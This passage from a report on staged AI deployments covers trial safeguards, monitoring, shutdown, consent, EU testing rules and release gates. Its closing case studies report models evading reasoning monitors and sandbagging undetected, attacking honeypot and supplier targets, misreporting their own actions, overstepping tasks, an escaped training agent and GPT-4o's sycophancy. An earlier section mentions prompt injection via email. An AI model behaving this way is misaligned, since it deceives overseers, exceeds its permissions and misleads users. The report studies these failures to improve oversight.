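Participants also know whether they have AI, and their expectations may change how hard they work. Researchers can at least hide this from the people who judge the results, as Penda did.

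### What a trial of weeks can measure

A trial of a few weeks is long enough to measure effects that are frequent, appear quickly and fall mostly on the participants. Examples are the time a task takes, the errors in a record, the share of warnings that staff act on, and the number of real bugs a team finds. With a comparison group and a few hundred participants, a developer can often estimate such effects well enough to act on them. The trial should still leave time for people to learn the tool, since Penda's first month was a poor guide to the next seven weeks.

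Rarer outcomes need a larger trial. Raising the recovery rate by half a percentage point would matter greatly across a country, but Penda couldn't have established an effect that small in eleven weeks without many more clinics. The cost of a larger trial may be reasonable for a medical tool that millions of people will use.

Measuring slow effects requires a comparison group that goes without the tool until those effects appear. During Penda's study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. This improvement might last for years, or clinicians might come to depend on the warnings and do worse whenever the system is down. Penda could find out by switching the tool off for a random group after a year, if it judged this safe for patients. Effects on hiring and pay would also take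 a year or more to measure, and few developers will withhold a tool from half their customers for that long.

For some effects, even a long trial has no usable comparison group. Researchers can contain local spillovers by assigning whole towns at random, so that people who share a labour market all get the model or all go without. They can't do this for software that the whole world uses. When a maintainer fixes a flaw that Mythos Preview found, partners and outsiders get the same patch, and so do any attackers who want to study it. The best available evidence on attacks is therefore the trend over several years, which also reflects every other model released in that time.

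## Running a trial safely with real users

Longer trials with more people reveal more, but they give the model more chances to harm someone. A developer therefore has to decide before the trial starts whom to admit, what the model may do, which records to keep and who can stop the trial. Each of these protections has a drawback, usually less privacy for participants or a less useful model. Most also protect participants better than they protect anyone else.

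### Vetting and account security

Vetting keeps some attackers out, but it also excludes legitimate users, sometimes by mistake. OpenAI apologised in 2026 for an error that disrupted access to its Daybreak security programme. Users who received an email asking them to verify again had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. A defender who loses a tool mid-investigation may be worse off than one who never relied on it. Unless a developer suspects misuse, it should therefore let existing users keep working while it corrects its own mistakes.

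Approved accounts become targets for attackers. If the participant is a company, the developer also has to trust the company's employees and suppliers, most of whom it has never vetted. The developer's own contractors are another risk.

#### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They had used the model regularly for two weeks by the time Bloomberg reported the access, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

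Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. According to a later bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control.

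The weak point in these accounts was a supplier, and they don't suggest that Anthropic chose its partners badly. Every organisation that joins a trial brings its own suppliers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each organisation has a 99% chance of keeping its access secure during a trial. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. A developer should therefore plan for a breach even if it trusts every participant.

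Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the problem from outside the company. If so, for two weeks the public's safety depended partly on the intruders not wanting to attack anyone. A developer can reduce this dependence by giving access to named people instead of whole organisations, ending it automatically when someone leaves a project, and looking for use that doesn't fit the participant's stated work. Named access is inconvenient when a security team urgently needs to bring in a colleague, but the inconvenience was probably justified for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

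### Limits on tools and spending

Once the right people have access, the developer can limit the damage that they or the model can do by accident. It helps to sort the model's actions by how easy they are to undo. An agent in an email account might read messages and save drafts freely but ask before sending anything. Deleting a message could mean moving it to a folder that the agent can't empty.

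Spending limits are easier to set because the developer can calculate the largest possible loss. If 1,000 participants each let an agent spend up to $200 a week, the agents can't lose more than $200,000 a week. A limit on each purchase also helps, since it gives someone time to notice a series of bad ones. But many harms involve no spending, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, so an agent also needs limits on how many messages it sends and to whom.

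A developer can give the agent its own email address and payment card instead of the user's. The agent then can't read the user's private email, and the user can cancel the agent's card without cancelling their own. However, an agent with an empty inbox can't do much of the work people want from it, and the developer learns little about how it handles a full one. It makes sense to start with separate accounts and connect the user's own later.

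### Logging and monitoring

The developer needs a record of what the user asked, what the model read, which actions it took and what the user approved. Without the record of actions, nobody can tell which of an agent's 300 emails it sent by mistake, or undo its changes in the right order. For GPT-6 Cyber, Johnson reported that OpenAI had added monitoring for rule-breaking, along with more frequent checks with the company when someone requests high-risk work.

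A browser agent's log may contain intimate information, such as the user's medical appointments and messages from friends who don't know about the trial. Deleting the log quickly protects the user and their friends, but it also keeps the developer from investigating harms that appear months later. One compromise is to keep the list of actions for a year and delete the text of messages and web pages after a few weeks.

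A developer can't always keep its promise to delete records. In a lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to retain consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that this obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but that the newspaper was still demanding a set of user data from April to September 2025. Participants should know about this risk before they join. The most reliable protection is to collect only what the trial needs, because a court can't order a company to hand over data it never collected.

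#### The dispute over Daybreak Blue data

Monitoring also produces records that the developer may use for other purposes. In late October 2026, OpenAI emailed users of Daybreak Blue, the less permissive tier, to say that from 29 November it would use their sessions on personal accounts to improve its models. According to the email, quoted in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026), this would apply "even when the 'improve the model for everyone' setting is off".

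OpenAI's proposal was particularly awkward because it had required individual users to turn on a stricter form of account security to join, which automatically excluded their data from training. The proposal would override that exclusion. Business and enterprise customers were exempt.

The sessions can contain a client's code or unpatched flaws, as Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI had not explained whether it would filter out such flaws, how long it would keep the material or whether people would read it. Users also worried that OpenAI would train models to compete with their businesses. Infobae linked their distrust to the case of two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. They had uploaded drafts about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, to OpenAI's Codex shortly before OpenAI presented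 its own proof. OpenAI denied having trained on their data, but outsiders cannot check such a denial.

After the complaints, OpenAI sent a second email promising a separate opt-out. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could continue to opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. That purpose is narrower than the one in the first email, which was to improve OpenAI's models, "including" their safeguards.

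Matin is right to distinguish monitoring for abuse from training on users' work. Letting users opt out of monitoring would defeat its purpose, because attackers would be the first to opt out. But the need for monitoring doesn't justify training a general model on a researcher's methods, which the researcher can reasonably refuse without giving up access. Some uses fall in between, such as training a classifier to recognise attacks. A developer should tell people before they join whether they can refuse these uses, since someone halfway through a project can't easily leave.

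An opt-out can also be hard to use. One user asked on OpenAI's forum how to tell when Codex was in a Daybreak session. The first email announced that individuals would lose API access to Daybreak Blue on 20 November, although they could still use it in Codex. To keep API access, they would need a business account, which the data change didn't affect. Independent researchers therefore got weaker privacy than companies, for work that may be just as sensitive. Even a researcher willing to share everything can't consent for the client whose code they are examining.

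### Human review

An automated monitor can read every conversation, but somebody has to decide what to do about its alerts. Suppose the invented trial from the section on small deployments has 30 conversations involving misuse among its 300,000. A sensitive monitor catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate conversations. A lenient one catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Reviewers spend five minutes on each alert.

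| Monitor | Misuse caught | False alarms | Time to review all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 27 of 30 | about 3,000 | about 250 hours |
| Lenient | 18 of 30 | about 300 | about 27 hours |

The sensitive monitor finds nine more cases but requires about 25 hours of work for each. That work is worth doing to catch an attempt to break into a hospital, but not to catch spam. A developer can use different thresholds for different harms, and should work out the staffing beforehand. If the monitor produces 250 hours' worth of alerts and reviewers have time for only 100, they will leave some serious ones unread.

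If the sensitive monitor blocked conversations instead of flagging them, it would interrupt legitimate work about three times per user during the month. Blocking an agent can also leave a job half done, for example with a customer's old record deleted and the new one not yet saved. It is better to block only what would do serious harm before a person could look at it, and review the rest afterwards.

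Many participants also find human reviewers more intrusive on their privacy than automated monitoring. The developer can hide names, show reviewers only the part of the conversation that triggered the alert, and record who looked at it. But reviewers are less accurate when too much is hidden. For example, a request to break into a server looks the same whether or not the user owns the server, and the message that shows who owns it may be from the day before.

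### A reporting channel

Participants notice failures that monitors miss, so they need an easy way to report them. A button next to each reply is enough for a wrong answer. For serious incidents, participants need to reach a person who understands the product and can restrict the model. The early Bing testers in India had no such contact. The developer should also accept reports from people outside the trial. Someone who receives a strange message from an agent won't know whom to tell if the message doesn't identify the agent.

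More reporting means more work for participants. Someone who fills in a form after every error is testing the model for the developer, and may want to be paid or at least allowed to talk about the trial.

#### The Sora protest

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, publicly shared a way to use it. In their open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI would reward only a few of them, chosen through a competition, by screening their films. The artists also objected that OpenAI had to approve every output before they could share it, and concluded that the programme was more about publicity than criticism. They said they weren't against using AI in art.

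In response to the artists' protest, OpenAI said taking part was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). OpenAI said it had given the artists free access and would support them through grants and events. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the artists only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details during development.

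OpenAI answered the complaint about pay fairly well. People who get a tool for free and don't have to use it are more like customers than employees. But OpenAI also said the artists helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on first, so it did benefit from their work. A reasonable rule is that a developer should pay people when it sets them tasks, expects reports or asks them to look for failures. Payment also improves the evidence, because a trial of unpaid enthusiasts will include few people who dislike the product or are short of time.

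A developer has good reasons to stop testers from publishing a fake video of a politician or an unfixed security flaw. But if it must approve every output before publication, it can also hide the dull and broken ones, giving the public too good an impression of the tool. This matters even more in a safety trial, because testers who can't describe failures publicly can't correct the developer's account of how the trial went. The developer could list what testers must keep secret, set a date when the secrecy ends, and leave them free to criticise everything else.

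The protest also harmed testers who had nothing to do with the letter, since OpenAI closed Sora to all the artists after three hours. The harm to the public was small, partly because, as Goldman noted, the artists had shared access to a hosted service and not the model's weights.

### Incident response and shutdown

Before the trial, the developer can name a person who may pause it without asking anyone, and a deputy for nights and weekends, so that staff know who is in charge when a serious report arrives. The person with this authority should not also be responsible for the launch date. After a report, staff first stop the harm, then save the records before they are routinely deleted, find out who else the failure has affected, and tell those people. They look for the cause once the harm has stopped.

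Shutting off access does not necessarily stop an agent. It may have started a program on another computer, scheduled an email or given a second agent part of the job. A full shutdown therefore has to end running tasks, cancel scheduled ones and revoke the agent's passwords and keys. The developer should rehearse this with real accounts. In OpenAI's slow response of September 2026, a person was already investigating, which suggests that the delay was in deciding on or carrying out the shutdown rather than noticing the problem.

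A quick shutdown can harm people who rely on the model, such as a blind person using it to find a room in an unfamiliar building, or a clinic that has stopped keeping paper forms. If the person in charge worries about such users, they may wait too long to shut it down. The developer can make the decision easier by building ways to restrict the model without shutting it down fully, such as letting it read and answer but not act. The developer can also ask participants to keep their old way of working until the trial ends, so that a false alarm only inconveniences them for an afternoon.

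### People who never agreed

Participants in a trial can read the terms, ask questions and leave, but most other people the trial affects can't. If an agent answers a participant's email, the sender has not agreed to let a model read it. If an insurance company joins a trial, its customers have not agreed to let an unreleased model help with their claims, and the company can't agree for them just by signing a contract.

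Developers also hear less from these people. Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, observe that methods designed for users have difficulty reaching people whom a system affects indirectly. Thumbs-up ratings from the insurance company's staff don't show whether a customer understood the letter.

Many trial uses of a model don't require consent from the people affected, just as comparable cases without AI don't. A person who emails a company doesn't get to choose whether a careful employee or a new trainee reads the message, and it would be absurd to make them sign a form first. Similarly, if an agent drafts a reply and an employee checks it, the recipient faces about the same risk as before.

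The comparison with a trainee fails when the agent could harm the recipient in a way that they would not expect from a person and can't undo. An agent might follow a hidden instruction in one customer's email and forward another customer's file, which few trainees would do. It might also repeat this mistake with 500 customers in one morning. The developer can then either get consent or reduce the risk until consent no longer seems necessary.

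Asking bystanders for consent is practical when they have a continuing relationship with the participant. An insurance company in the trial, for example, can tell customers about it and offer to have a person handle their claim without a longer wait. This costs money and makes the trial less representative, since customers who refuse may differ from the others. Asking for consent is impractical when the bystander is a stranger who receives one email, but the agent can at least identify itself and give an address for complaints, and the developer can prevent it from sending sensitive information to new addresses. Bystanders should also be able to claim compensation more easily than participants, who accepted some risk in return for early access.

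### Van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, proposes a more general answer in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He argues that nobody can predict all the social effects of a new technology, so introducing it is a kind of experiment on society. He derives 16 conditions for a responsible experiment from the four principles of medical research ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly.

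The table applies these conditions, in shortened form, to a pilot like Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude in Chrome with 1,000 subscribers. The first seven conditions are about avoiding harm, the next two about doing good, the next four about autonomy, and the last three about justice.

| Condition | In a browser-agent pilot |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to gain the knowledge | Met once internal tests have found the common failures |
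| 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with attention to privacy | Possible, but the records include other people's messages |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | The developer is able to; its willingness is hard to judge |
| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonable | Partly met by blocking banks' sites and requiring approval |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Met if each increase depends on what the last stage showed |
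| 6. A flexible set-up that avoids lock-in | Met while users can easily go back to browsing by hand |
| 7. No undermining of resilience | A small pilot poses little danger here |
| 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefit | Modest: mostly time saved |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Unclear if a user approves an action the agent misdescribed |
| 10. Informed subjects | Users are; their correspondents usually aren't |
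| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | None |
| 12. Influence for subjects over the experiment | Users can give feedback but can't stop the pilot |
| 13. A right to withdraw | Users have it; their correspondents don't |
| 14. Protection for vulnerable subjects | Possible for users; the developer doesn't know who else is vulnerable |
| 15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Users save time while others share the risk |
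| 16. Reversal of harm, or compensation | A user can cancel an order but can't recall a secret |

The pilot does fairly well on avoiding harm but badly on autonomy and justice. Nearly all the failures in the second half of the table occur because the users' correspondents are also subjects of the experiment. If only users counted as subjects, the pilot would meet most of the conditions.

Van de Poel relies on information, legitimate approval, influence and the right to withdraw rather than individual consent from everyone, which would let one person veto a technology that affects a whole town. This approach suits a power station, which has identifiable neighbours and a local council, better than an AI agent, whose 1,000 users may write to people in 50 countries who are not represented by any single elected body.

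Requiring government approval for every browser pilot would be excessive, since the most likely harm is a mistaken purchase. Requiring it is more reasonable for a model that can attack a power grid, because bystanders could lose far more and could not protect themselves. For ordinary pilots, a developer could instead ask a small outside panel to represent bystanders, and publish the panel's advice. The panel would not be democratic, but it would be better than leaving the developer and its customers to judge risks to other people.

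The first condition is the most useful in practice because it requires the developer to explain why a safer method would not be enough. A pilot to find out whether people read what they approve would meet this condition, but one to find out whether an agent can fill in forms would not, since staff can test that on copies of websites.

### The comparison with phased drug trials

Limited deployments resemble drug trials, which also expose people in stages. In phase 1, researchers usually give a drug to a few dozen people to check its safety and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. After approval, the company and regulators keep watching for rare side effects.

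A limited deployment follows the same basic reasoning as a clinical trial. Early participants face more uncertainty so that later users face less, and a small trial can miss a rare harm. A developer could also treat an agent's permissions like a drug's dose, increasing them for each new group of participants only after the previous group has done well. The agent could start by reading, then write drafts, then send messages to known contacts, and finally act without approval.

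The largest difference between a clinical trial and a staged AI release is who makes the decisions. Drug companies generally need permission from a regulator and an ethics committee before giving a new drug to anyone. In large trials, an independent committee often reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. An AI developer usually chooses the participants, reviews the results and decides whether to release the model itself. If it says its staged release works like a clinical trial, it is claiming the credibility of a process without including the independent oversight.

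A patient who takes a drug usually bears most of the risk, though overuse of antibiotics also makes infections harder to treat in other people. With an AI agent, harm to others is the ordinary case, so the user's consent does less to justify the risk. Agents also face deliberate attacks that drugs do not, since any page a browser agent visits may contain a prompt injection. Passing the equivalent of a phase 3 trial would provide little evidence that an agent could resist attacks written a year later.

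Adopting the full drug-trial procedure would be a mistake for most models, because it takes years and a chatbot would be obsolete before phase 3 ended. But developers could quickly copy the independent monitoring committee. Three or four outsiders with access to the incident reports and the power to publish a recommendation to stop would delay a trial only if something went wrong. Written stopping rules would be even easier to adopt. A developer might, for example, commit to pausing if an agent twice sends confidential information to a stranger.

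### The European Union's rules on real-world testing

The EU's AI Act makes several of these ideas law, but only for a limited set of trials. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The current rules are in Articles 57 to 61, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in its marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

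#### Sandboxes

Articles 57 to 59 of the EU AI Act cover regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a public authority, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57* sets out. The plan can include tests in real-world conditions if the company and the authority agree on specific protections. The authority advises on risks and can suspend the tests if the company can't reduce a serious one.

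Companies benefit from joining the sandbox because the authority can't fine them for breaking the Act if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. They also get a report that they can use later as evidence of compliance. They remain liable for any damage to other people, which is sensible because those people took no part in the agreement.

Article 59 lets companies reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest, in areas such as health, energy and transport. The company must keep the data in an isolated environment, delete it afterwards, and not let the processing lead to decisions about the people concerned. OpenAI could hardly have used this article for its Daybreak plan, which was meant to improve a commercial product.

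#### Tests outside a sandbox

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act allow real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox, before the systems go on sale. The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its purpose, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a public benefit. The Omnibus extended Article 60 to AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including cars and aircraft.

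A company must meet several conditions before and during the test:

- **Approval.** It submits a plan to the national authority that supervises the market. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may usually go ahead, unless national law rules out silent approval.
- **Duration.** The test may last as long as it needs to, up to six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
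- **Consent.** People must agree freely, after learning what the test is for, how long it will last and how to have a decision reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. There is an exception for law enforcement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then not harm the people concerned.
- **Reversibility.** Somebody must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
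- **Incidents.** The company reports serious incidents and reduces the danger at once. If it can't, it suspends or ends the test. It also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system, and is liable for damage.

These rules protect some people who don't use the system themselves. A job applicant may be a subject of the test even if only the employer uses the software, which is why the consent form has to explain how to reverse a decision. But the Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, which probably doesn't include a stranger who gets an email from an AI agent.

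The reversibility condition would be the hardest for an agent to meet. An employer can ignore a ranking of applicants and start again, but nobody can reverse an email that its recipient has read, so an agent under these rules might have to draft emails without sending them.

#### Do the rules cover a preview of a general-purpose model?

Article 60 of the EU AI Act mostly doesn't apply to limited releases of general-purpose models, because it covers high-risk systems and these models have no single purpose that would make them high-risk. For example, a preview for programmers doesn't count as a test of a recruitment tool just because the model could rank job applicants. But if a participating company uses the model to rank applicants, the company may itself become responsible for a high-risk system.

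A developer can't avoid the Act by calling its release a preview, either. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Supplying a model to European customers in the course of business probably counts as placing it on the market, even if they pay nothing. The developer then has the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, which include documenting the model and, for the most capable models, assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. These duties don't require a consent form, a six-month limit or the ability to undo what the model does.

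A sandbox could fill part of this gap. *Chapter VI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes a new provision that lets the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, set up its own sandbox. Developers of frontier models have little reason to apply while they can run previews without one. They might apply if the AI Office offered something they can't arrange themselves, such as agreement in advance on what evidence would justify a wider release.

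## Deciding whether to widen, hold or withdraw access

A developer that waits until the end of a trial to define success can call almost any result good enough, especially when a launch date is near. It can prevent this by setting the rules for the decision before the trial begins. Those rules need to specify what evidence will be used, what threshold it must meet, who will decide, and how the developer will respond to a failure. Staff also need to have rehearsed the rollback.

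The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advises developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and be ready to pause development or deployment if those protections are missing. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a plan that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed for incidents after release. A company first works out how its model could cause harm. It then defines "triggers", such as an unusual pattern of use or an outside report of misuse, and writes down who does what when one occurs. A trial needs thresholds for dangers that the developer can measure before it widens access, and triggers for dangers that it can detect only when they occur.

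### A sample gate for an agent preview

In this invented example of a gate, a developer has given an email agent to 1,000 people for 30 days. Each person gave it two tasks a day, for a total of 60,000, and the developer wants to offer the agent to 10,000 people next.

| Part of the gate | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Confirmed leaks of confidential information; tasks in which the agent exceeded its instructions; the monitor's success at catching planted leaks; testers' written objections |
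| Threshold for widening | No leaks; overstepping in fewer than 1 task in 1,000; the monitor catches 90% of planted leaks; staff have answered every objection |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety, who has no launch target to meet. Two outsiders see the same evidence and may publish a disagreement |
| Response to failure | After one leak, the agent may only write drafts until staff have fixed the cause, and the 30 days start again. After two, the developer withdraws it |
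| Rollback | Using real accounts, staff have twice stopped every running task within ten minutes and restored the previous version within a day |

Some risk remains even if the monitor reports no leaks. If it catches 90% of leaks, the rule of three puts the upper bound at about 1 leak in 18,000 tasks. The next 10,000 users would set the agent 20,000 tasks a day, so it could still leak about once a day. A developer that finds this unacceptable can run a longer trial or keep blocking the agent from writing to new addresses in the next stage. It should do this calculation before the trial, while it can still change the trial's size.

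Someone else might reasonably allow overstepping in 1 task in 500. But once the limit is in writing, the developer has to explain any change to it, and the two outsiders can ask why it was changed after the results came in.

A rehearsed rollback also depends on how engineers build the shutdown control. OpenAI created a system called Control Room after it responded slowly to an escaped training agent in September 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so it works even if a research project has no shutdown procedure of its own.

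### What developers publish about their gates

Developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but say much less about how they move from one group of users to the next. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur across companies' policies, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and internal and external oversight.

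OpenAI is fairly open about who decides. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who make the final decision are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. OpenAI wrote that the advisory group and the board committee "may" be involved in the safety reviews between the three stages of a model's life, which leaves it unclear when they have to be.

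The threshold for release is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a model with High capabilities is released. The framework sets High capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It leaves out harms that are both gradual and possible to remedy, and a model would not reach any of these levels by flattering users, however much it did so.

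Developers give even less detail about the steps within a release. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities from its alpha testers to Daybreak Blue users, but didn't say what it would need to learn from the testers first. A developer has one good reason to keep its criteria secret during a trial, which is that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it until access widened. The developer could still give the criteria to an outside evaluator before the trial and publish them afterwards.

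### GPT-4o's sycophantic update, April 2025

OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on real users before releasing it, and the results wrongly supported release. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

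The fault came from several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

#### What the tests measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which involve no live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users and how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured invented facts and deception, but mainly to track overall progress, not to block a launch.

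The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. It compared their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how they used the service. The new version did well, as it had in most of the offline evaluations. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

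Some of the expert testers who talk to each OpenAI model before launch thought that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague warning against good results on nearly all its quantitative measures. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

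#### The rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

This was a good way to run a rollback, because the quick fix reduced the harm while staff did the slower work properly. But some people had been talking to the flattering version for up to four days, and restoring the old version could not reverse any decisions the flattering one had encouraged.

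#### Did the trial reward the fault?

One explanation is that a trial fails when the fault raises the scores used to judge success. This fits the A/B test well, because people often prefer agreeable replies and flattery could therefore raise the ratings. OpenAI had also used similar ratings in training, so the trial was a poor check on whether training had gone wrong.

OpenAI's offline evaluations didn't test for flattery, though nothing in its description suggests that they rewarded it. The expert testers had noticed something wrong, but OpenAI had no rule for what to do when testers objected and the figures looked good. The company needed a measure that would get worse as flattery increased, and a rule that let testers delay the launch over a doubt they couldn't explain. For the measure, it could have had testers state false beliefs to both versions of the model and counted how often each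 one agreed.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps if people tire of flattery, but those who still enjoy it after a year will keep rating the model highly.

The second account contains a more useful change, a promise by OpenAI to let problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, announce small updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down. But testers had already given this kind of warning, so the blocking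 rule matters more than extra feedback.

### Four release decisions in 2026

By 2026, developers had several ways to learn about a model before its full release, but outside users' experience played little part in the best-known decisions about access.

| Model | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdrew both in June, then restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations | Government action |
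| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI released it in phases from September | Internal tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it in September | Internal tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI released it in November | Internal tests, with some outside testing |

#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed for selected users. On 12 June, days after Anthropic unveiled them, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic disabled both for everyone. A company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities could hardly have complied otherwise.

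Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5 stayed offline, even though Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. Allowing Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who had access, since it could check a short list of organisations but not the public. The Fable line later returned, and by November OpenAI was comparing its own models with Fable 5.2.

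The government may have had good evidence, but outsiders couldn't assess it. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to officials deciding company by company who could use the newest models, a practice they also followed in the GPT-5.6 preview. The suspension shows that a government can withdraw access quickly, but it is a poor example of how to restore access because nobody outside the negotiations knew what Anthropic had to demonstrate.

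#### GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

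OpenAI's case rested largely on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol 59%. OpenAI also built a honeypot, a tempting but forbidden target, by placing weak security systems around very hard tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

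One reason for doubt, from the same document, is that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When researchers told it to underperform on tests, it could do so undetected. OpenAI noted that these conditions were artificial and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. Even so, the company was relying on good test results from a model that was harder to monitor.

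However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found in other tests that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results could be correct, because a model may avoid one kind of forbidden target and attack another. The honeypot was a modified version of a test that OpenAI's earlier models had failed, so it was better evidence that the company had fixed a known fault than that Astra would respect limits in other situations.

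Some of OpenAI's test requests came from real use of earlier models, so users of those models had contributed indirectly. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced the wider release on the day Astra's first customers got the model, so those customers could have had little influence on the decision to widen access.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor, including inaccurate accounts of its own actions. The model also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

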